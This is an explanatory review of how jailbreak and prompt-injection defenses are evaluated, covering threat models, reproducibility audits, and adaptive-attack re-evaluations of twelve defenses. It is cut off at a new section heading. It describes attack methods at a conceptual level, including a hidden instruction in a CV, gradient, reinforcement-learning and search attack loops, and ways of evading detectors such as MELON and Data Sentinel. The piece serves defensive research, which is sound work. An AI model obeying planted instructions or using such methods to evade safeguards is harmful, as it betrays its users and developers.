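# How Defenses Against Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections Are Evaluated, and When Their Results Can Be Trusted

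## Jailbreaks, prompt injections and what a robustness claim says

A large language model (LLM) produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Companies build chatbots, coding tools and email assistants on such models, and they train the models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two kinds of attack on these systems. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow a third party's instructions and is planted in data the model reads, such as a web page, an email or the result of a tool call.

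Researchers and companies often report that their defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections stop almost all attacks, but later tests often show that most attacks get through. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although attackers had almost never succeeded in the original evaluations of most of the twelve. The defenses were the same, so the difference lies in how people tested them.

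### The two attacks and whom they harm

Suppose a developer trains a story-writing app for children never to swear. A user gets it to swear by asking for a play about a foul-mouthed sailor and insisting that the dialogue be authentic. This is a harmless jailbreak. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the general form. The attacker takes a prompt P_harm that the model would normally refuse, applies a transformation T, and sends the disguised prompt P_j = T(P_harm). The jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that the model's response fulfills P_harm. The judge uses the original request because the disguise may hide what the attacker wanted. A model that answers the undisguised request has a safety problem, but it has not been jailbroken. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore tests each hazardous prompt both as written and after an adversarial rewrite,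 and measures how much worse the model behaves on the rewritten version.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example of prompt injection. A recruiter's software uses an LLM to score each CV against the job requirements. One candidate hides a line of text in the CV with an instruction to approve it for interview, and the model follows the instruction. This works because an LLM has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. It receives both as a single stream of tokens and predicts the next token.

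Jailbreakers and prompt injectors control different parts of the model's input. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write that input as a triple ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the developer's standing instructions, u the user's message and d the outside data. A jailbreaker writes u, while the candidate with the doctored CV writes only a piece of d and is working against the people who wrote s and u.

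Jailbreaks and prompt injections also differ in their victims. The person who jailbreaks a model gets what they asked for, and *Beware EviLLM* (2026) points out that in many cases it is unclear who the victim is. It may be the developer, who is embarrassed, or a member of the public, if the answer helps with a crime. A prompt injection usually has a definite victim, the user, whose files leak or whose assistant sends emails they never asked for. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in his collected posts, *Prompt injection* (2025), that the severity depends on what the application can do. Tricking a translation app into talking like a pirate is harmless, but tricking an assistant that can search and send its owner's email can do serious harm.

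Many authors, including Damianakis and Psounis, also speak of "direct" prompt injection when a user's own message overrides an application's instructions, such as by getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor. This overlaps with jailbreaking, so "prompt injection" below refers only to instructions planted in content the model reads.

The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injections matters when reading a robustness claim, because a defense can do well against one and badly against the other. Willison warned in 2024 that a filter trained on jailbreaks may catch a disguised request for a dangerous recipe but miss a polite request to forward the latest sales figures, which isn't harmful on its face. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The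 sentence is content to report if the user asked for a summary of the document, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. A detector that sees only the sentence therefore cannot classify it correctly in both cases.

### Five families of defense

The simplest defenses add text to the prompt. Microsoft's Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it.

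Other developers train the model on known attacks and hope it learns to resist ones it has not seen. StruQ and Meta SecAlign do this for prompt injections, and Circuit Breakers does it for jailbreaks.

A filter adds a detector before or after the model without changing the model itself. The detector is usually a small classifier trained on examples of harmless and hostile text, and the system blocks whatever it flags. Meta's PromptGuard works this way.

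Other defenses use hidden checks, which depend on something the attacker supposedly does not know. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the model does not repeat the key, the text has presumably taken control of it, so the system rejects the text. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a harmless request to summarize. Any tool call that appears in both runs probably came from the data, since the second run did not include the user's request.

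The fifth family assumes that the model will sometimes be fooled and limits what a fooled model can do. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, describe recent work as converging on this strategy. One version is plan-then-execute, which Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) explains with an example. When asked to send today's schedule to the boss, the system fixes its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. It will read the calendar, then write to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can still corrupt the text of the email, but it cannot change the recipient. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, goes further by having a model write a short program for the task and tracking which values in it came from untrusted sources. These designs help much less against jailbreaks, where the answer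 itself is the harm.

Other papers classify defenses differently. Xu and colleagues sort jailbreak defenses by the stage at which they act, from screening the input to revising the output. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, divide defenses into prevention and detection because the two need different tests. A defense that changes the model can make it perform worse on its usual tasks, while a detector can raise false alarms.

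### What the attacker knows and can do

A static attack exists before the test and does not change in response to the defense. It typically comes from a published collection of prompts that worked on an earlier model. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the particular defense being tested. The attacker, who may be a person working by hand or a program, usually proposes candidate texts, observes how the defended system reacts, keeps the promising ones, varies them and tries again.

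Some attacks fall between the two. Many papers use an existing general search algorithm with its standard settings. One example is GCG, which uses a model's gradients to choose tokens. Such an algorithm optimizes, but nobody has fitted it to the defense, so Nasr and colleagues do not accept it as adaptive. The reasoning goes back to research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier err. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that researchers had developed all existing attacks and settings against existing defenses. Such an attack may well fail against a new defense merely because it is a poor fit.

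How well the loop works depends on what the attacker gets back, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output.
- With black-box access and scores, the attacker can only send inputs, but each reply comes with probabilities. A rejected attempt that lowered a detector's confidence from 0.99 to 0.70 is then a useful step.
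- With black-box access to outputs alone, the attacker sees the final text or the final verdict and nothing else, much as an ordinary customer of a chatbot does.

An attacker can know a defense's design without having access to the model's weights. In the nineteenth century, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning, arguing that it is unreasonable to assume a defense's algorithm will stay secret, even when attackers have only black-box access. The defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. Randomness drawn afresh for each input is acceptable, but a fixed random vector that the system adds to every output is not, because anyone who knows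 roughly what the output should have been can recover the vector by subtraction.

Data Sentinel's hidden key is easy to replace, but MELON's hidden substitute request is closer to being part of the design. Nasr and colleagues measured how much keeping it secret helped. Their automated search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defense, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew the paper and the code. Secrecy helped a little, but the defense mostly failed even without a leak. Attackers also no longer need much skill to read the code. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper, AI coding assistants went through the code of three defenses, including MELON and Data Sentinel, found the hidden prompts and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

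A threat model is a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defense. Without one, a robustness claim is either impossible or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no limits could tamper with the model's weights.

### Reading "from 60% to 1%"

A paper might claim that its defense cuts attack success from 60% to 1%. These figures are attack success rates (ASR), the share of attack goals that a judge counted as achieved, first without the defense and then with it. A reader needs to know the following before drawing any conclusion about security.

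1. Who was the attacker? If the attacks were static, the 1% describes how old attacks fare against a new defense. Even with adaptive attacks, it is a floor under what the best permitted attack could do, because a stronger attack can only raise it. The space of possible attacks is also absurdly large: Damianakis and Psounis put the number of texts just 50 tokens long at around 10^250.
2. How many tries did the attacker get at each goal? This is the attempt budget. If every try had an independent 1% chance, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, slightly worse than the 60% without the defense. Real tries are not independent, so the true figure could be a good deal lower, but an attacker usually needs only one success.
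3. What was in the test set? Jia and colleagues found that the original success rates for StruQ and its relative SecAlign rested mainly on a single injected instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase. A large set can be narrow as well. Chang and colleagues sorted the attacks in nine benchmarks by nine properties and found that 13% of the possible pairings of categories appeared in none of them.
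4. Who or what was the judge? A judge that overlooks successes makes a defense look better than it is, and one that miscounts refusals as successes does the opposite. Judges that are themselves models can be fooled, which is why Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.
5. Which version of which model? The 60% belongs to one model at one time. If the provider updated the model between the two measurements, some of the fall may be the provider's doing.
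6. How often does the defense block harmless inputs? That share is its false positive rate (FPR). A filter that blocks everything brings attack success down to zero.
7. How well does the system still do its ordinary work? A defense can spoil this, its utility, without blocking anything, for example when retraining leaves the model worse at summarizing or at answering questions.

### Three ways to repeat a study

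Someone who doubts the 1% can start with a reproduction, which means running the authors' code on their data to see whether it gives the same number. A replication repeats the method with new data or a new implementation to test whether the result depended on incidental details of the original. A re-evaluation tests the published defense with attacks, data or measures that its authors did not use, so it is the one of the three that can reveal a stronger attack.

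A result can be reproducible and still mislead about security, because real attackers can use prompts that the experiment didn't test. Sending the same prompts to the same model again will give roughly the same 1% attack success rate, but this confirms only that the authors reported their experiment correctly.

Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching against both static and adaptive attacks on one benchmark, AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent uses tools and encounters planted instructions. The benchmark's own static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the researchers' adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. (The paper's chart, as Willison transcribes it, has higher static rates, 28% for Spotlighting and 21% for Prompt Sandwiching. The 1% presumably comes from one of the weaker static attacks.) There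 is no reason to think any of these figures is wrong, and the low ones could probably be reproduced, but someone deciding whether to let an agent read strangers' email needs the adaptive figure.

Failure to reproduce a result also does not show that the defense is ineffective, because the provider may have retired the model, making the reported number impossible to check. When a defense is re-evaluated, Carlini and colleagues count an attack as a break only if it stays within the threat model stated for that defense. If a paper claims a 1% attack success rate against attackers who see only outputs, a successful white-box attack is worth knowing about but does not refute the claim. A successful attack by someone who sees only outputs does refute it, even if the attacker has read the paper.

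## Audits of published papers and their reproducibility

To reproduce or re-evaluate a defense, researchers need to know which model its authors used, which attacks they ran and how they scored the answers. Published papers often omit some of this. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, measured how often this and related problems occur in research on LLMs and security.

The team looked at papers from January 2023 to December 2024 at eight leading conferences, four on security (IEEE S&P, NDSS, ACM CCS and USENIX Security) and four on software engineering (ICSE, ISSTA, FSE and ASE). A keyword search gave over 1,000 candidates, and they kept the 72 whose main contribution depended on an LLM. Of these, 38 study the security or safety of language models, and the other 34 use the models for security work, such as finding vulnerabilities in code.

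### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

Two reviewers from a team of fifteen independently read each paper and checked it for nine pitfalls. They discussed their disagreements and took 25 of the 648 ratings to a larger group. Agreement was moderate, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers marked a pitfall "present" if it affected the whole paper, "partly present" if it affected only some of the work, and "likely present" if the evidence was strong but indirect. The table counts only papers in which they marked the pitfall "present".

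| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training data comes from the internet, and nobody checks it for tampering | 3 |
| Label inaccuracy | A model labels data or judges answers, and nobody checks its decisions | 8 |
| Data leakage | The model has trained on test data or on other data it would not have in practice | 15 |
| Model collapse | A model trains on text that other models wrote | 10 |
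| Spurious correlations | The model relies on features unrelated to the task | 4 |
| Context truncation | Inputs are too long for the model, so it sees only part of them | 14 |
| Prompt sensitivity | Every model gets the same fixed prompt, or one too vague for the task | 13 |
| Surrogate fallacy | The authors extend their findings to models they did not test | 14 |
| Model ambiguity | Readers cannot tell exactly which model the authors used | 53 |

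Each of the 72 papers had at least one pitfall rated present or partly present. Their authors discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found, including those rated partly or likely present. No paper discussed model ambiguity, although it accounts for 53 of the 134 ratings in the table. The audit was strict about model ambiguity, rating it present if even one detail was missing, such as the exact version of a commercial model.

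A pitfall does not always distort a paper's results. Data leakage was present, partly present or likely present in 47 papers, but 27 of those were only "likely" cases, typically because the test data had been online before the model's training ended. To see how much leakage could matter, Evertz and colleagues added a fifth of the test data to the training data of a vulnerability detector. This raised its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.11. But when they tested seven existing models for memorized material from PrimeVul, a well-known set of vulnerable code, they found none, as the models could not complete any of 100 commit messages or 100 functions.

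Papers on language models themselves did about as well as the rest. The 24 papers on the security of LLMs had an average of 19.91% of the nine pitfalls, and the 14 on the safety of generative AI had 19.84%, or a little under two pitfalls per paper. The average was 27.78% for papers on repairing vulnerabilities and 15.28% for papers on fuzzing (testing software with large numbers of generated inputs). The team chose not to disclose which paper had which pitfall, so readers can't calculate separate rates for defenses and attacks.

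The nine pitfalls do not include the lack of an adaptive attacker, though two are related to it. Label inaccuracy covers jailbreak studies that trust a judge model without checking it, and prompt sensitivity covers robustness tests in which the model gets only a generic instruction to be a helpful assistant. A defense paper could avoid all nine pitfalls and still report a near-zero attack success rate because it tested only a list of old prompts. The audit is good evidence that papers leave out details needed for reproduction, but it provides no evidence about how hard their authors tried to break their own defenses.

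### Changing model versions

Ambiguity about which model was tested matters because two models with the same name can differ a lot in how vulnerable they are to attacks. Providers regularly update their commercial models, and each dated version is called a snapshot. Downloadable models also come in several versions, partly because of quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits.

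Evertz and colleagues tested the effect of both by putting a secret key in the model's standing instructions and telling the model to keep it confidential. They then ran about 1,000 attack attempts of 16 types, including jailbreaks, and counted an attempt as successful if the key appeared in the model's answer.

For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against the November 2023 snapshot and 16.1% against the January 2024 snapshot. With this many attempts, chance cannot explain the difference. For GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 1.0% against the May 2024 snapshot to 0.1% against the August snapshot. Rates for the three GPT-4 Turbo snapshots ranged from 1.8% to 2.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

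Suppose a paper tests "GPT-3.5 Turbo" using the January snapshot without a defense and the November snapshot with a defense that does nothing. The defense appears to cut attack success by about 70%. Both measurements are correct, but a reader who sees only the name "GPT-3.5 Turbo" can't tell that the snapshot changed.

The differences between quantized models were even larger. The team got its copies from two distributors, Ollama and TheBloke, and measured these attack success rates:

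| Model and distributor | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Not quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

Evertz and colleagues conclude that heavily quantized models appear more vulnerable. This fits CodeLlama and Llama 3.1, but Ollama's copy of Llama 2 was least vulnerable at 2 bits, perhaps because it had become too incoherent to repeat the key. So one can't correct for quantization with a rule of thumb. The distributor matters too. At 4 bits, attacks succeeded almost four times as often on TheBloke's copy of CodeLlama as on Ollama's, so "CodeLlama 7B, 4-bit" doesn't fully describe the model.

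All these figures come from one fixed set of attacks, so readers can use them to compare versions of a model but not to judge how secure any version is.

The model that acts as judge can also change. In another of the team's experiments, a June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 found 82% of the hateful posts in a test set, while a January 2024 preview snapshot found 41%. The study the team was re-implementing identified its model only as GPT-4. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) makes the same point about StrongREJECT, a judge for jailbreak tests. Its developers' evidence that it judges correctly does not automatically carry over when someone replaces the underlying model.

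Even a paper that names its models precisely can become impossible to reproduce if the provider withdraws them. Spotlighting specifies text-davinci-003 and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024, two months before the paper appeared. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) started from 69 articles that used OpenAI's services and reproduced two, both only in part. Withdrawn models were only one of the obstacles, but the paper suggests that researchers who use commercial models also run their experiments on an open one, which no provider can withdraw.

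Model updates need not be a problem if someone documents them. When Microsoft released an improved Phi-3-mini under the same name in June 2024, it published results for the old and new versions and identified the exact revision. Researchers who re-evaluate a defense can also avoid the problem by running old and new attacks on the same model. Nasr and colleagues did this for Spotlighting, so a change of model can't explain the gap between its results against static and adaptive attacks.

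### How developers first tested sixteen defenses

Nobody seems to have counted how many defense papers use an adaptive attacker. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) covers 932 papers, but it examines the attacks they describe and how many of these the benchmarks include. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) states that most evaluations of agent security use a fixed attack strategy and most leave out false positives. That is probably right, but the survey gives no count to support it. On a much smaller scale, *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports that three of six comparable defenses came with a usable false positive rate.

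There is no census, so the table below covers individual defenses, starting with the twelve that Nasr and colleagues attacked. The entries for Spotlighting come from *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024), and those for RPO come from *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024). For the other ten, the descriptions of the attacks mostly follow Nasr and colleagues.

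The last four are preprints from 2026. *Self-Evolving Defense* and *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, which introduces a defense called HARD, describe agents whose protections change as they encounter new attacks. *SkillShield* adds security instructions to the prompts of coding agents. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* introduces RETA, which trains a model to reason about whether an instruction serves the user's task.

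Nasr and colleagues picked their twelve to cover different techniques, and the four preprints are only examples of recent work, so the table can't be used to estimate how common any practice is. A dash marks an open entry and does not mean "no".

| Defense | Venue | Attacks in the first evaluation | Any adaptive attack | Benchmark | False positives reported | Code or weights released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
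| Spotlighting | CAMLIS 2024 (security) | Variants of one keyword attack | No, only discussed | Own set of 1,000 documents | No, utility only | Prompts, in the paper |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Online guide, 2024 | — | — | — | — | — |
| RPO | NeurIPS 2024 (machine learning) | GCG, PAIR, handwritten jailbreaks and others | Yes | JailbreakBench, HarmBench | No rate, utility only | — |
| Circuit Breakers | NeurIPS 2024 (machine learning) | — | — | HarmBench | — | Weights |
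| StruQ | USENIX Security 2025 (security) | Mainly an instruction to print a fixed phrase | — | — | — | Code |
| Meta SecAlign | Preprint, 2025 | AgentDojo's static attacks | — | AgentDojo | — | Weights |
| Protect AI Detector | Company release, 2024 | — | — | — | — | Weights |
| PromptGuard | Company release, 2025 | Fixed sets of known attacks | — | — | — | Weights |
| PIGuard | ACL 2025 (language processing) | — | — | — | Yes | Weights, training data |
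| Model Armor | Company product, 2025 | — | — | — | — | No |
| Data Sentinel | IEEE S&P 2025 (security) | Handwritten rules and GCG | Yes | OpenPromptInjection | Yes | Code |
| MELON | ICML 2025 (machine learning) | Fixed sets of known attacks | — | AgentDojo | — | Code |
| Self-Evolving Defense | Preprint, 2026 | Benchmark attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo, X-Teaming | Yes, for jailbreaks | AgentDojo, AgentDyn, DTap, HarmBench | Utility | — |
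| HARD | Preprint, 2026 | Four static and two adaptive | Yes, for direct injection | — | — | — |
| SkillShield | Preprint, 2026 | RedCode's test cases | — | RedCode | Yes | — |
| RETA | Preprint, 2026 | AgentDojo's attacks and six adaptive ones | Yes, on 40 cases | AgentDojo | Utility | — |

In the Spotlighting paper, Hines and colleagues thought carefully about an adaptive attacker but never tested one. Their 1,000 documents all contain a version of the same attack, which tells the model to forget its instructions and answer with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole answer, so a summary that also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack. They say that a looser count shows the same trends. Under the stricter count, datamarking, which puts a special character between the words of the untrusted text, reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success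 rate on summaries from around 50% to 3.1%.

They then consider what an attacker who had read the system prompt could do. Markers at the start and end of the text are easy to fake, so they advise against using them. Datamarking fails if the attack contains no spaces, so they suggest inserting random markers at random places. With k characters drawn from an alphabet of N, an attacker has a 1 in N^k chance of guessing the marker. This reasoning is sensible, but it only covers attacks that fake the marker. An attacker can also leave the marker alone and write something persuasive enough that the model follows it anyway, and no experiment in the paper tests this.

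Spotlighting has three versions, which also makes its re-evaluation harder to interpret. Nasr and colleagues describe the defense as using delimiter tokens, which fits the version that Hines and colleagues advise against. If Nasr and colleagues attacked that version, their result does not directly show how well random datamarking or encoding would resist attack.

Zhou and colleagues ran an adaptive test of RPO, which adds 20 tokens after the user's message. They had optimized the tokens against three attacks: GCG, a set of handwritten jailbreaks, and PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until it works on another. The abstract reports that RPO cuts attack success on GPT-4 to 6%. That figure is for PAIR on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, where the rate without RPO was 50%. On HarmBench, a broader set of 400 requests, PAIR's success rate against GPT-4 fell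 only from 33.8% to 31.2%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement on HarmBench is much smaller. They also identify the commercial models only as "GPT-3.5-Turbo" and "GPT-4", an ambiguity that Evertz and colleagues found in most papers.

In the adaptive test, PAIR and GCG attacked a model that already had RPO's tokens in place. On Vicuna, an older open model, PAIR's success rate rose from 16% to 20% and GCG's from 0% to 1%. On Llama 2, the rate stayed at 0%. The paper compares these results with "adaptive" results for competing defenses, but it used the ordinary attacks on two of them, SmoothLLM and rephrasing, because they were not straightforward to attack adaptively. The figures for those two are identical to the static ones. Nasr and colleagues later got past RPO 98% of the time, so a "yes" in the adaptive column can be very weak evidence that a defense is robust.

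Three of the four preprints from 2026 report adaptive attacks, but these attacks test only part of what the defenses are meant to stop. *Self-Evolving Defense* uses AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, two programs that query the defended agent and refine their prompts based on its answers, with a fixed number of queries per goal. The goals are the harmful requests in HarmBench. HARD's two adaptive settings are direct injections. In both cases the adaptive attacker writes the user's message, so neither test covers prompt injection.

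RETA's evaluation includes six kinds of adaptive attackers who plant text, but it tests them on only 40 of AgentDojo's test cases, ten from each of its four simulated settings. The selection favors cases where the undefended agent was already vulnerable, which makes the test harder, to the authors' credit. But with 40 cases, even an attack that failed on all of them could still have a true success rate as high as about 7% on cases like these, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

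The table supports only a few guesses about differences between venues. Data Sentinel, presented at a security conference, and RPO, presented at a machine-learning conference, both report adaptive attacks, so the type of conference doesn't seem to determine whether a paper includes them. Data Sentinel reported near-zero missed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues later bypassed it in every case. Reviewers at leading conferences of both kinds evidently accepted adaptive tests that were too weak. Company releases vary in how much they let outsiders check. Anyone can download PromptGuard and attack it on their own computer, but with Model Armor they can only send inputs to Google's service. The adaptive tests in the 2026 preprints may mean that authors have responded to criticism, but the evidence is weak because there are only four examples, one of which has "adaptive" in its title.

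### Whether the code is available and runs

There also seems to be no published count of how many papers on jailbreak or prompt injection defenses come with working code. The available counts cover broader or related fields. Many security conferences run an artifact evaluation, in which volunteers check the code, data and instructions that authors submit and award badges to submissions that pass.

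*Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the largest audit, by Olszewski and colleagues. The audit took more than eight person-years and covered 744 papers on machine learning and security, published from 2013 to 2022 at the same four security conferences that Evertz and colleagues used. Only 298 papers had artifacts. The team ran 46% of these, and 20% gave the results that the paper had reported. The team therefore reproduced the results of at most about 60 papers, or 8% of the total.

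Availability has probably improved since then. Rani (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, collected artifacts for 1,892 (83%) of 2,268 papers on all topics at these four conferences from 2023 to 2025. But 504 of those had no code, leaving 61% of papers with code that someone could try to run. The two studies cover different kinds of papers, so the comparison is rough. USENIX Security now requires authors to release their artifacts.

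*From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, August 2026) audited 104 papers that use LLMs to reproduce or confirm vulnerabilities in ordinary software. These papers are recent and face some of the same difficulties as papers on defending LLMs. Chen could reach the artifacts for 59 of them online. Two more had been reachable at first, but their links expired before he could download the files, because they pointed to a service that hosts anonymous copies during peer review.

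Chen then tried to run 18 of the artifacts. Ten completed their workflow as released, and one more did after he installed missing software. Several of the remaining seven relied on outside services or datasets, or lacked a usable list of the software they needed.

Some artifacts ran successfully without showing what they were supposed to show. Chen examined a benchmark of 102 cases, each with a script that tries to trigger a known vulnerability and reports whether it worked. He was able to run 30 of the scripts against patched versions of the software, where the vulnerability no longer exists, and 20 still reported success. Some scripts simply forced the program to crash, which would work on any version. An artifact reviewer who ran such a script and saw the expected message would have confirmed the result. Tests of jailbreaks have the same weakness, since a faulty judge will give the same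 wrong verdict every time someone reruns the code.

Badges are also unreliable in software engineering. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* reports that half of the artifacts with a "reusable" badge no longer met the badge's requirements a year later. According to *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025), 11.9% of ICSE papers that use LLMs had the "reusable" badge, compared with 29.1% of other ICSE papers. Only half of the LLM papers reported their text-generation settings, although the share rose from 31% in 2023 to 58% in 2025.

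Outsiders can attack a detector if they have its weights, but they need its training data to check whether its developers tested it on attacks it had already seen in training. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-evaluates a range of prompt injection detectors and finds only two whose developers published enough for this check. PIGuard's developers released the training data itself. Most of the others at best name their data sources.

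To test a defense against other people's attacks, researchers also need working code, which is often unavailable. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) explains that attacks are hard to rebuild from papers alone because papers often describe only a small change to a prompt or program, while an attack's success depends on how the model generates text, what counts as a refusal and how the automated judge works. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports difficulty comparing its method with earlier adaptive attacks because reproducible implementations were lacking. A researcher with a new defense and little time can quickly download a list of old jailbreaks, but may have to build a strong adaptive attack from scratch.

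## Re-evaluations of published defenses with adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack can be built from existing methods. Nasr and colleagues, whose study appeared at USENIX Security 2026, tailored such methods to each of the twelve defenses they tested and gave the attacks more computing power than is usual in defense papers.

### The loop behind adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues divide the trial-and-error loop of an adaptive attack into four steps: propose, score, select and update. There are three main ways to automate the loop.

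A gradient attack requires access to the model's weights. GCG, one such attack, calculates which token swaps should make the reply the attacker wants more probable, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. In its original form, it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize 20 tokens. The gradient also poorly predicts the effect of a swap, because text can't change by tiny amounts as an image's pixels can. The team considers such attacks unreliable and used one only on RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time.

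In a reinforcement learning attack, a second language model acts as the attacker and learns from its results. In each session, the attacker sent a text to the defended system, received the reply and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. The team ran 32 sessions per goal and used the scores to adjust the attacker's weights to make successful approaches more likely. The team also gave the attacker the methodology section of the paper that introduced the defense.

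One search attack kept a database of earlier attempts and did not update the attacker model's weights. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a selection of these attempts with their scores and generated eight new variants at a time. Another model rated each result from 1 to 10, and the program kept strong candidates of different lengths and kinds to avoid narrowing the search to a single idea. The search ran for at most 800 queries.

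Scoring is the hardest step to get right. If the score records only success or failure, the attacker learns nothing from early attempts, which mostly fail. A finer score can rise without the attack getting closer to success. Against StruQ, the attacker found that repeating a phrase many times raised its score, but only because language models tend to echo repeated text.

Stopping an attack too soon can also make a defense look stronger than it is. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker's first prompts all failed. Midway through training, it found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them.

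### Results for the twelve defenses

The table shows the best automated result against each defense. The AgentDojo figures come from 80 scenarios in three of the benchmark's four settings. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model. The static column shows how often AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded when Nasr and colleagues ran it themselves. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

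| Defense | First evaluation | Static attack, AgentDojo | Adaptive attack | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 3.1% (datamarking) | 28% | 99% | Search |
| Prompt Sandwiching | — | 21% | 95% | Search |
| RPO | 6% (PAIR, GPT-4) | — | 98% | Reinforcement learning |
| Circuit Breakers | — | — | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| StruQ | 4% (GCG) | — | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 5% | 96% | Search |
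| Protect AI Detector | — | 15% | 90% | Search |
| PromptGuard | — | 26% | 94% | Search |
| PIGuard | — | 0% | 71% | Search |
| Model Armor | — | 28% | 90% | Search |
| Data Sentinel | Almost no missed attacks | — | Bypassed in every case | Reinforcement learning |
| MELON | — | 0% | 89%; on Llama 3.3 70B, 76% without and 95% with knowledge of the design | Search |

To defeat Data Sentinel, the attacker had to evade the detector and also switch the model from one task to another, such as from judging the sentiment of a text to deciding whether it was spam. The hijacked model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

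The two figures for MELON come from different methods of attack. Without any knowledge of the defense, the search found by chance texts that triggered the harmful tool call in the real run but not in the hidden summarizing run. With access to the paper and the code, it quickly found a more reliable method, making the planted instruction conditional on the task.

With no defense, the static attack succeeded 30% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and the search succeeded 100% of the time, so Spotlighting made almost no difference to either figure. Against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, also undefended, the static attack succeeded 0% of the time and the search 75%. A developer could therefore have added a useless defense to GPT-5 Mini, run the static attack and truthfully reported that no attacks succeeded. Spotlighting's 1% static rate is probably also low mainly because the model already resisted the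 static attack, since the figure matches a run on Meta SecAlign's model, where the rate was only 5% without Spotlighting.

Some defenses helped a little. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard lowered it to 49%. But Nasr and colleagues ran the search only once per scenario and say that results vary a lot between runs, so small differences between defenses mean little. Their results also don't apply to plan-then-execute designs such as CaMeL, which they left out because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

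### Narrow tests and lack of adaptation

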